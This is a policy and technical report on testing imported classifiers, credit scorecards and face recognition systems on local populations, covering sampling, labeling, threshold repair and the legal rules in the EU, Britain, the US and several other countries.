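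A few labeling mistakes can make a classifier's recall look far worse than it is. If a sample contains 100 real violations and about 20,000 harmless posts, a labeler who wrongly marks 0.5% of the harmless posts as violations adds about 100 false ones. The classifier probably won't flag most of these, and each one it doesn't flag will count as a miss. A second person should therefore check every post that the first marks as a violation.

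*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates each day what share of views goes to rule-breaking content. Pinterest samples posts more often if they have many views or a high risk score, then weights each one by the inverse of its chance of selection to keep the estimate unbiased. A language model labels the posts at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. One daily sample gives separate figures by the viewer's country, so a platform with this system could check many countries at once, although the sample would contain few posts for a small country.

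Risk-based sampling is more useful for estimating how common violations are than for estimating recall. Suppose the top 5% of posts by risk score contain 80% of violations, and labelers review 10,000 posts from that group and 10,000 from the rest. Compared with a random sample of the same size, the margin of error on the share of violating posts falls from about 20% of that share to 13%. But for a classifier that flags the same top 5%, the margin of error on recall grows from 8 points to about 10, because the sample contains only about 10 violations the classifier missed, instead of 20.

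*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes software for another way to reduce human labeling. A machine labels everything, people label a small random sample, and the difference between the machine and human labels on that sample is used to correct the machine's total. In its simplest form, this improves on human labels alone only if the machine disagrees with people less often than violations occur, which here means on fewer than 0.5% of posts. A language model that performs as badly on Arabic as the guard models in Sabadin and colleagues' test would disagree with people more often than that.

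### Credit: outcomes that arrive late, and only for some people

A lender can't know on the day of application whether a borrower will repay. *Credit Scores* (2024) notes that conventional American scores predict whether a person will fall at least 90 days behind on any debt in the next eight quarters, so checking those predictions fully takes two years. A full test before launch therefore needs past local loans, with each borrower's records as they stood on the day of application. A local bank or credit bureau may have them. By a standard approximation, 1,000 past loans, including 100 defaults, would be enough to estimate an AUROC of 0.70 to within about 0.06. That is precise enough to catch a model that fails abroad, but far too imprecise to detect gaps like those between the shared and national store-card models, which were under 0.01.

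A lender without past loans can run the model silently, so that it scores real applicants while the existing procedure makes the decisions. Within days, this shows whether register fields arrive in the expected units and how many people the model would refuse. After a year or two, it shows how well the model ranked the people whom the existing procedure accepted. A lender that is new to the country has no existing procedure, and would need a local partner's applicants. (In moderation, silent running pays off much sooner, because people can label the posts at once. With live face recognition it shows the false alerts but not the misses.)

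Even with local data, a lender doesn't learn how the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusual data from Monedo, a German company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally refuse. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of those it approved in the normal way.

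Testing a scorecard only on normally accepted loans overstated its AUROC by about 0.12. A cheaper correction, which needs no random lending, reduced the error to about 0.01. It uses an existing score to estimate each refused applicant's risk, fills in the missing outcome at random according to that risk, and repeats this many times. A lender new to the market may have no reliable local score to start from, but in the researchers' simulations, using even a badly distorted score gave better estimates than ignoring the refused applicants.

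Approving loans at random gives the cleanest answer, but it costs money. About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 random loans defaulted, some 530 more than at the normal default rate. Lenders can limit their losses by keeping trial loans small. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) draws on nine months spent with lenders and start-ups in Nairobi, where companies without local loan data often began with "expert scorecards", which one consultant called guesswork. The start-up Moonshot assumed that people with a lot of money moving through their accounts would repay its first loans of 500 shillings, about $4. Borrowers repaid only about 20% of the money. An employee explained that such customers borrow from five or six lenders and don't mind small penalties.

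At that repayment rate, 1,000 loans would lose about $3,200, which is a cheap way to find out that the main assumption was wrong. Small loans can't show how the same people would treat a debt of $400, when the penalties would hurt.

### What a test can repair, and with how much data

The easiest fix is to change the decision threshold. *Digital Guardians* (2025) ran Perspective API on 1,592 reader comments from German newspapers. At a threshold of 0.8, it flagged six comments and missed 323 hateful ones. A threshold of 0.38 worked best, and a buyer with labeled comments could have made that change in a minute.

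Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, trained one model to sort news articles in 16 African languages by topic. A threshold decided whether the model labelled an article itself or passed it to a person. With one threshold for all languages, only 79.5% of the model's automatic Somali labels were right. A separate Somali threshold raised that to 94.4% by passing 42.9% of Somali articles to a person, up from 9.5%. Between 100 and 200 labels per language were enough to set the thresholds, provided they came from the traffic the system would handle. In a second experiment, on tweets, thresholds set on one official sample and tested on another fell well short of the target for Moroccan Arabic.

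Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities, as the odds multiplier did for the loan model. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026), which moved emotion classifiers between collections of text, tested recalibration with 25, 50 and 100 labels from the new collection. For one collection, about 50 labels worked nearly as well as the full set. Another needed more because small random samples often contained no examples of the emotion. Similarly, if 0.5% of posts are violations, a random sample of 100 posts has a 61% chance of containing none. For a third collection, the gap hardly shrank with more labels, so poor calibration was not the main problem.

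A model that ranks cases poorly needs fine-tuning (further training on local examples). *Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.672 for a small classifier moved between three English hate speech datasets.

| Labels from the new dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.672 |
| 200 by people | 0.765 |
| 2,000 by people | 0.891 |
| Machine labels only, from Llama 3 | 0.861 |
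| Machine labels plus 200 by people | 0.865 |
| Machine labels plus 2,000 by people | 0.899 |

At first, most of the benefit came from machine labels, and it took 200 to 800 human labels to beat the best method without them. This is encouraging for a buyer with little money, but all the data were in English. On one dataset, 35% of Llama 3's most confident labels were wrong, and nearly all of these errors were harmless posts marked as hateful. A machine labeler used in another country would also apply the standard of hatefulness it learned in training, which may differ from the local one.

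Results are more uneven in languages with less data. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hateful and abusive posts in 15 African languages, reports that a small classifier's average F1 score rose from 37 with no local examples to 53 in the 20-example setting. The score for Swahili rose from 44 to 75, but the score for Tigrinya fell from 49 to 40, so a buyer can't assume that a few examples will help.

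Buyers of face recognition can rarely fine-tune the matcher because the supplier controls the network. Fine-tuning on a few examples has quickly improved gender classification, but it may not do the same for matching. In practice, buyers can raise the match threshold or buy a different system.

Rebuilding a model is the only repair that can add inputs the old one lacked, such as the German credit bureau data missing from the shared store-card model, but it also requires the most recorded outcomes. *The Challenger* (2025) used American loan records to study when a lender should switch to a model built on new data, and found that the best time depends on how quickly the new model learns and how much switching costs. Until then, the lender can use an imported model.

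After any repair, the buyer needs fresh local data to check it, because the repair will look better than it is on the data used to choose the new threshold. A buyer with 400 labeled local cases might use 200 for the repair and keep 200 for the check.

### Can small and poor countries afford this?

A ministry buying one system for a few million people may have no laboratory, no labeled data and little bargaining power, which makes local testing difficult. Testing is hardest for face recognition, where proving very low error rates in every group takes thousands of volunteers. It is much easier for moderation, because the platform can pay for a few weeks of labeling, and for thresholds, which need a couple of hundred labels.

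Countries can share much of the rest. Anyone who moderates posts in AfriHate's 15 languages can start with that dataset, though its selected posts can't replace a random sample. For faces, several governments could recruit one regional pool of volunteers and test every supplier's algorithm on their photos. NIST's data suggest this would work reasonably well in West Africa, where one algorithm confused Ghanaian men with Nigerian men about as often as it confused Ghanaian men with each other. The same photos can also serve for several tests, as the National Physical Laboratory's did.

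The governments would have to keep the photos secret, or suppliers could train on them. Knott and colleagues point out that because NIST keeps its test sets secret, independent experts can't check them for flaws. A joint laboratory owned by several governments could at least let each of them inspect the data.

A regional test doesn't cover each country's cameras, photo database and threshold, so every buyer would still need a small trial of its own. A few hundred people are enough for that trial if the regional test has already measured false matches, because the trial then only has to measure missed matches. Credit tests are harder to share because credit registers and definitions of default differ by country. For a lender new to a country, making a few hundred very small loans may be the best test available.

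## Where testing on local data is legally required

Few laws require anyone to measure a system's errors on the people of the country where it will be used. Rules about representative data and duties on public bodies to look into possible bias are more common, and none of the main ones sets a maximum error rate. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has the most explicit wording about local data, but that part does not apply until December 2027.

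| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | Before use? | Position in December 2026 | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 42 | Suppliers of high-risk systems sold in the EU | Training and test data suited to the place of use | Yes | Starts December 2027, or August 2028 for some products | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU bank capital rules, Articles 174 and 179 | Banks that use their own models to set capital | Data representative of the bank's own borrowers | Yes, for capital | In force | Supervisor can refuse permission |
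| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 15 and 42 | Online platforms | Accuracy of automated moderation, by official language for the largest | No | In force | Fines of up to 6% of turnover |
| UK equality duty | Public bodies | Reasonable enquiries into possible bias | Yes, and afterwards | In force | Court review |
| UK face recognition plan | Police and other public bodies | Independent tests for bias | Not settled | No bill before Parliament yet | Watchdog, court injunctions |
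| US Regulation B | Lenders that use age in a credit score | Validation on the lender's own borrowers | Not always | In force | Regulators, lawsuits |
| US bank guidance on models | Banks | Checks on a vendor's data and results | Yes | Not binding | Bank examiners |
| US memorandum on federal AI | Federal agencies | Tests that reflect real-world use | Yes | Deadline was April 2026 | Agency must stop using the system |

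### The AI Act's rule on the place of use

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, which include scoring people's creditworthiness and identifying people by their faces from a distance. It does not class content moderation or checking a traveler against their passport as high-risk.

Under Article 10(4) of the EU AI Act, the data that a supplier uses to train, validate and test a high-risk system must take into account the features of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of its intended use. Article 10(3) also requires the data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative", including, where applicable, of the people on whom the buyer will use the system. The 2026 amendments did not change either paragraph. The European Commission's *Article 10* reproduces the amended text.

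Articles 10(3) and 10(4) leave the supplier a lot of room. The duty in Article 10(4) applies only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", and Article 10(3) lets a supplier meet its standard with a combination of data sets. A Dutch company that wants to sell its credit model in Portugal could add some Portuguese loans to a mostly Dutch collection, and the text doesn't specify how many would be enough. The Commission's summary of the article states that data sets must be free of errors, but the binding text requires this only "to the best extent possible".

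Suppliers have an incentive to go further because, under Article 42(1), regulators presume that a system meets Article 10(4) if the supplier trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting where it will be used (European Commission, *Article 42*). The Dutch company would then not have to argue about how much Portuguese data its purpose requires. Recital 122, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, limits this presumption to the relevant data-governance measure (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 122*).

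The presumption depends on which data the supplier used, not on how well the system performed. A model that did badly on its Portuguese test set would still qualify for it. Other parts of the Act require suppliers to test a high-risk system before selling it, achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare that level in the instructions. They don't have to declare a separate figure for each country, so a supplier could quote one average for the whole EU.

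According to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, some buyers must also assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. This applies to public authorities and to anyone who uses the system to judge creditworthiness. A buyer could complete the assessment from the supplier's documents, without running the system.

The EU AI Act covers every supplier that sells in the EU, so an American or Chinese company exporting to Portugal has the same duties as a Portuguese one. It gives much less protection to people outside the EU. When Cognitec or Idemia sells facial recognition software to the British police, no EU rule requires the company to test it on British faces.

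### Why the AI Act's duties start late

The high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. Rules for the listed high-risk uses, which include credit scoring and face identification, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

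The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on how suppliers manage quality. A supplier therefore has no official data standard to consult on how many Portuguese loans count as "sufficiently representative".

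Whether the extra time will help is disputed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels has only gained time. Raposo also objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. The evidence about credit models and face matchers suggests that the demand for local data is one of the Act's better-founded parts, because average accuracy in one country is a poor guide to accuracy in the next. It's also among the most expensive for a small supplier, which would need data from every country where it sells.

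The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless the supplier significantly changes their design. Systems for public authorities get a longer transition instead of a permanent exemption.

### Banks that calculate their own capital

Bank regulation has required something like local data for much longer. A bank must hold capital in case its loans go bad. To work out how much, it can use standard percentages set by regulators or, with its supervisor's permission, its own models of how likely its borrowers are to default. The ECB grants this permission only if the bank meets the requirements of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, according to its guide to internal models (ECB, 2026).

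Article 174 of that regulation requires the data behind a statistical model to be representative of the bank's "actual obligors or exposures", meaning its own borrowers and loans. The bank must also validate the model regularly, partly by comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. Article 179 requires the borrowers in the data used for the bank's estimates, and the lending standards at the time, to be comparable with the bank's own. The economic conditions behind the data must also be relevant to current and foreseeable ones. Where data are poor, the bank must add a larger margin of caution to its estimates.

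These requirements apply to imported scorecards, so a bank that used German loans to estimate defaults in Spain would have to show that the German borrowers were comparable to its Spanish ones. Britain has kept the same rule since leaving the EU. Its bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), expects a firm that builds a model on external data to consider whether the data fit its own experience and to make any necessary adjustments (*Data representativeness*, 2024).

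Similar rules exist outside Europe because the European rules follow international standards from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors. A provision of Bahrain's bank rulebook dated April 2008 (*CA-5.8.61*) requires the borrowers in a bank's data to be "closely matched to or at least comparable with" the bank's own borrowers. It also requires the bank's estimates to perform well on cases outside the sample used to build them.

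These rules have three gaps that matter for an exported credit model.

- They protect the bank's solvency, so they bind only banks that use their own models for capital. A bank on the standard percentages, or an online lender that isn't a bank, can decide who gets a loan with a foreign scorecard and never meet them.
- They refer to the borrowers a bank has, and not to the applicants it turns away. Testing on accepted borrowers alone makes a model look better than it is, as Monedo's loans in Spain showed.
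- They work badly for a new entrant, which has no actual borrowers in the country yet. It would usually start on the standard percentages, just when its model is least tested.

### Accuracy by official language

The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on online platforms. Article 15 requires all but small companies to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report must include indicators of the tools' accuracy and their possible error rate. Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report every six months and to break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. These platforms must also report how many moderators they have for each language.

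This is the only EU rule discussed here that requires a company to publish performance figures for separate groups of users. It requires them only after the system is in use, and it lets the company decide what counts as an error. The easiest figure to produce is the share of automated removals that the company reversed after an appeal.

That figure can look good even when the classifier is bad. In the hate speech example, 0.5% of posts are hateful, and the classifier flags 400 hateful and 1,990 harmless posts out of every 100,000. If the platform removes them all, 83% of its removals are mistakes. If users successfully appeal 1% of those mistakes, the platform reverses about 20 of its 2,390 removals and can report an error rate of 0.8%. The calculation also leaves out the 100 hateful posts that the classifier missed.

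Appeal rates also vary between countries. If Finnish users appeal twice as often as Romanian ones, the Finnish error rate will look twice as high even if the classifier is equally good in both languages. A reader of the reports might conclude that Romanian moderation works better, when Romanian users may simply be less aware that they can appeal.

A breakdown by official language is also a poor substitute for a breakdown by country. One German figure covers Germany and Austria, and one English figure covers everyone in the EU who posts in English. There is no figure for Arabic or Turkish, because neither is an official EU language, although millions of EU residents speak them. In HateDay, tools did far worse in Turkish than in French.

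The same Act has a more flexible duty that could cover these gaps. The largest platforms must assess the serious risks their services create, both every year and before they launch features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must take regional and linguistic aspects into account. The Act lists testing and adapting algorithms as a possible remedy, but each platform chooses which remedies to use, subject to yearly audits and possible fines from the European Commission. A random sample of Turkish-language posts from Germany would be an obvious part of such an assessment, but the Act doesn't specifically require one.

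### The Bridges judgment

The leading court decision on imported face recognition is the British Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). South Wales Police had used live face recognition from the Japanese company NEC at public events. The cameras may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018, according to the Court of Appeal's press summary. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff who was near two of the deployments, challenged their legality.

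Bridges won on three grounds. Officers had too much discretion over where to put the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist. The force's data protection assessment was deficient because it assumed no breach of privacy rights. And the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination.

A lower court had dismissed the equality claim, mainly because there was no firm evidence that the software was biased. The appeal judges thought that this "put the cart before the horse", since the duty exists to make public bodies find out. They set several requirements that apply to any public body buying AI:

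- It must consider possible discrimination before adopting a policy and keep doing so afterwards.
- If it lacks the relevant information, it has to obtain it, as far as is reasonable.
- It can't hand the duty over to anyone else, including a supplier.
- Calling the project a trial doesn't weaken the duty.
- Having an officer check each match doesn't satisfy it either, because people make mistakes too.

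The police did have some statistics from an officer who had reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and reported no bias by sex or ethnicity. About 98.5% of the false alerts were for people he classed as white north European, which leaves about three for everyone else. The judges said these figures meant little without knowing the sex and ethnicity of the people who had walked past.

The relative risk of a false alert depended on how many passers-by came from each ethnic group. If 1 in 200 belonged to ethnic groups other than white, their risk was nearly three times the white rate, but if 1 in 20 did, it was just over a quarter of the white rate. The police couldn't tell which was closer to the truth, because the system deleted the images of everyone it didn't match. Deleting them protected people's privacy but made it impossible to measure bias from ordinary use.

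NEC refused to disclose the make-up of its training data, which it considered commercially sensitive. A manager gave assurances that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities from several regions of the world. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, answered that nobody could rule out bias without thoroughly evaluating the data. The Court of Appeal held that commercial secrecy might be understandable but did not excuse the police from checking for bias. It did not decide whether the software was biased.

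Jain was right that the police couldn't rely on NEC's assurances. To check the software, they needed to run it on people whose identity and ethnicity they knew and count the errors, which didn't require the training data. The National Physical Laboratory ran such a test a few years later.

Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, see the case as a dispute about whether the government or the person affected should be responsible for testing. Making the government responsible makes sense because a passer-by has no access to the software, the watchlist or the other faces in the crowd.

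The judgment's remedy is weak. The equality duty covers how a decision is made, not its outcome, so a force that tests its software, finds a large gap between groups and keeps using it after considering the gap may still comply. Someone has to go to court to enforce the duty, and Bridges obtained only a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully. Four years later Essex Police, which has the same duty, bought Corsight's software based on test results that Corsight had supplied.

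### Britain's planned face recognition law

The UK government now wants a specific statute on police use of biometrics. In December 2025, its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* proposed that police follow set testing protocols. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, published on 4 November 2026, went further, promising to make it clear that independent testers must examine any facial recognition technology police use for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would be able to seek a court injunction against a force that doesn't comply.

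The framework would also cover public bodies other than the police, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). Businesses such as shops would get a separate code.

If Parliament passes a law along these lines, Britain will have a more direct testing requirement for face recognition than the EU has. On 17 November, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, was still looking forward to seeing the Police Reform Bill, which will contain the details (*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026). He welcomed the plan but asked who will decide whether a technology works well enough, how national standards will emerge, and whether the watchdog will have enough money.

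Another open question is what an independent test would have to include. Corsight's software did much worse on an Essex street than in its independent laboratory test, and gaps like this would go undetected if the law accepted one national laboratory test. Requiring every force to run its own street trial would reveal them, but would cost much more.

The announcement's wording also suggests that officials may consider the question of bias settled once an algorithm passes a test. The Home Office describes its new algorithm for searching old footage, which forces can start using in 2027, as proven to be "without bias". The laboratory's test of Idemia's software produced good results but was too small to prove that.

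### United States: guidance for banks, orders for agencies

In the United States, a lender that uses an imported credit score may have to validate it on its own borrowers. Regulation B, which implements the ban on discrimination in lending, lets a lender use an applicant's age as a factor in a credit score only if the scoring system is statistically sound. The lender may obtain the system from someone else, but if it can't validate the system on its own borrowers at first, it must do so once it has enough of them. A system that fails no longer counts as sound for that lender. The requirement doesn't apply to scores that leave out age.

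Bank supervisors deal with other models through guidance. The approach dates from 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks that buy a model to find out what data the vendor had used and how well those data represent the bank's own situation, and to compare the model's predictions with the bank's own outcomes. Both steps would help with a foreign model. Guidance isn't binding in the way a regulation is, but large banks have a strong reason to follow it because examiners can criticize their risk management.

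In April 2025, White House budget office memorandum M-25-21 gave U.S. federal agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, which includes many uses that affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test a system before deployment in a way that reflects the results they expect in the real world. They must also stop using any system that doesn't meet the safeguards, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

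The memorandum also requires an agency that can't see a supplier's code or data to test the system another way, for example by sending it queries and observing the outputs. South Wales Police could have done the same. But the memorandum binds only the federal government, so it doesn't cover city police departments, banks or social media companies. It also doesn't specifically require separate results by country of birth, though a border agency would learn little from a test without them.

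### Countries that import much of their AI

Rules on local testing would be most useful in countries that buy systems built for other populations. India, Kenya, Brazil, South Korea and Nigeria have laws on automated decisions or personal data, but none seems to have a general rule that requires a supplier or buyer to measure an imported system's error rates on local people before it is used.

South Korea comes closest with its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026 and covers "high-impact" AI, including loan screening and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. Companies must manage risks, provide human oversight and, as far as technically feasible, explain the system's results and give an overview of its training data. Large foreign companies need a representative in the country. A customer could learn from the overview that a model was trained on no Korean data, but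 the Act doesn't require the company to add any. The maximum fine is 30 million won (around $20,000), and the government planned to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 and Nigeria's of 2023 both require an organization to assess the impact of high-risk data processing before it starts. They also give people some protection against fully automated decisions. A regulator could reasonably expect the assessment for a face recognition system to include error rates on Kenyans or Nigerians. Neither statute explicitly requires these figures, and an organization could fill in the assessment form without them.

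Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of automated decisions that affect them and an explanation of the criteria. If a company refuses to explain because of trade secrets, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. The authority is not required to do so, and any audit comes after the system has already affected people. Brazil's Senate passed a broader AI bill in December 2024, which then went to the lower house.

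India has relied on voluntary guidelines for AI in general. Its 2023 data protection law requires organizations to ensure that personal data are complete, accurate and consistent if they use the data to make a decision about someone. This requirement covers the data about the person, not the model, so a lender could have an accurate file on an Indian applicant and still use a model that makes poor predictions for Indian applicants.

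In all five countries, the buyer can still put a local test in the contract. A government buying face recognition for millions of people has more power to insist on one than a small lender. A bank supervisor can also impose a data requirement without waiting for a general AI law, as Bahrain's did, but Bahrain's provision applies only to banks that use their own models.

### Representative data and measured errors

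A requirement for representative data is easier to enforce than a requirement for accuracy, because an inspector can compare the data with the population without running the model. It removes one common cause of failure, a population missing from the training data, but it would not prevent several of the failures in credit scoring, face recognition and moderation.

Data can represent a country accurately and still lack information a model needs. If the local credit register deletes late payments once the borrower catches up, a lender with a perfect sample of local borrowers would satisfy a rule on representative data, but its local customers would still get a worse model than its customers at home.

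Proportional samples also contain too few members of small minorities to measure their error rates. Suppose a supplier tests a face matcher on 1,000 people who mirror a country's population, and a minority makes up 4% of it. The test includes 40 members of that minority, who form 780 pairs. If none of those pairs produces a false match, the supplier has shown only that the group's false match rate is probably below about 1 in 260, which is too weak a guarantee for searching a police database. The supplier must therefore recruit far more minority volunteers than their share of the population, which makes the sample less representative in the ordinary sense. Article 10(3) leaves room for this because it refers to groups as well as to the whole population, but an inspector who only compared percentages would mark it as a fault.

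A data set can also be representative of a whole business but useless for part of it. For example, a bank might have 90% of its borrowers at home, where 6% default, and 10% abroad, where 12% default. A model trained on a representative sample of all its borrowers, with no information on country or anything related to it, predicts a 6.6% default rate for everyone. That is exactly right for the bank as a whole, but little more than half the true rate for foreign borrowers. Bank supervisors usually look at portfolios separately for this reason. The Danish central bank study found the same kind of error when it pooled French, Italian and Spanish firms.

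A rule requiring a measured error rate would also have weaknesses. The regulator would have to choose the measure, and Corsight's "bias differential" showed how a supplier can find one that makes its system look good. The result would depend on the threshold, the length of the watchlist and the weather. But if an error rate is published with the threshold and the number of people tested, a rival, journalist or court can check it, which they can't do with a statement that the training data came from many regions, like the one NEC gave in the Bridges case.

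### When a model for one country discriminates

Fitting a model to each country can give people with the same record different answers in different places. In the loan example with label shift, a low-income customer has a 10% risk of default at home and a 19.2% risk abroad. A lender that refuses anyone above 15% would accept the customer at home and reject one with the same file abroad.

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, bars lenders from discriminating against people legally resident in the EU because of their nationality or place of residence. Lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them. If a model predicts the wrong default rate in a country, the simplest fix is to add a constant for that country. This treats customers differently by where they live, so the lender needs such a justification.

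Local data is a lender's best justification for charging more in one country than in another. If the lender can show that 19.2% of similar customers in that country defaulted, under the same definition of default and with the same collection methods, the difference has an objective basis. A lender that charges more in Spain on a hunch, or because its old model did badly there, has a much weaker case. The rule against discrimination can therefore indirectly require a local test, at least for lenders that want separate models. It can also lead a cautious lender to use one model for everyone, which avoids the legal question but is less accurate.

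Nationality is riskier to use than residence. In Britain, the Equality Act counts nationality as part of race, and a lender generally can't justify direct race discrimination by showing that the statistics behind it are accurate. So a lender with good evidence that recent migrants from one country repay less often than others still couldn't use their nationality in a credit score.

In a related case in 2018, Finland's equality tribunal ruled against a lender that had refused a man credit partly because of a score that used his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. He had no record of payment defaults and would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal found that the lender had judged him on statistics about other people, not on his own finances, and ordered it to stop the practice under threat of a €100,000 fine.

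The lender's statistics may have been correct. Finland's positive credit register didn't exist yet, so the lender had little to distinguish applicants with clean files and relied on group averages. The register should make those averages less useful. In a country without such a register, banning group characteristics makes the lender's model fairer but less accurate at ranking applicants, which hurts safe borrowers the lender can no longer identify.

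Face recognition raises the same conflict over thresholds. An operator could equalize false matches by setting a higher threshold for groups whose scores run high, but a street camera would then have to guess each passer-by's ethnicity, which would be legally risky and often wrong. NIST advises setting one threshold to suit the worst-affected group, which avoids the guessing.

An airport gate is different because it reads the traveler's nationality from the passport. With the Innovatrics algorithm, a Ghanaian impostor using a compatriot's passport would have a much better chance of getting through than a Polish one. A stricter threshold for Ghanaian passports would close that gap. If genuine Ghanaian travelers also get higher match scores, as some groups did in earlier tests, the gate might reject them no more often than before. If they don't, it would reject more of them, and they would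 wait longer because of their nationality. The border agency can find out which by testing a few hundred Ghanaian volunteers, and without that test it couldn't defend either threshold.
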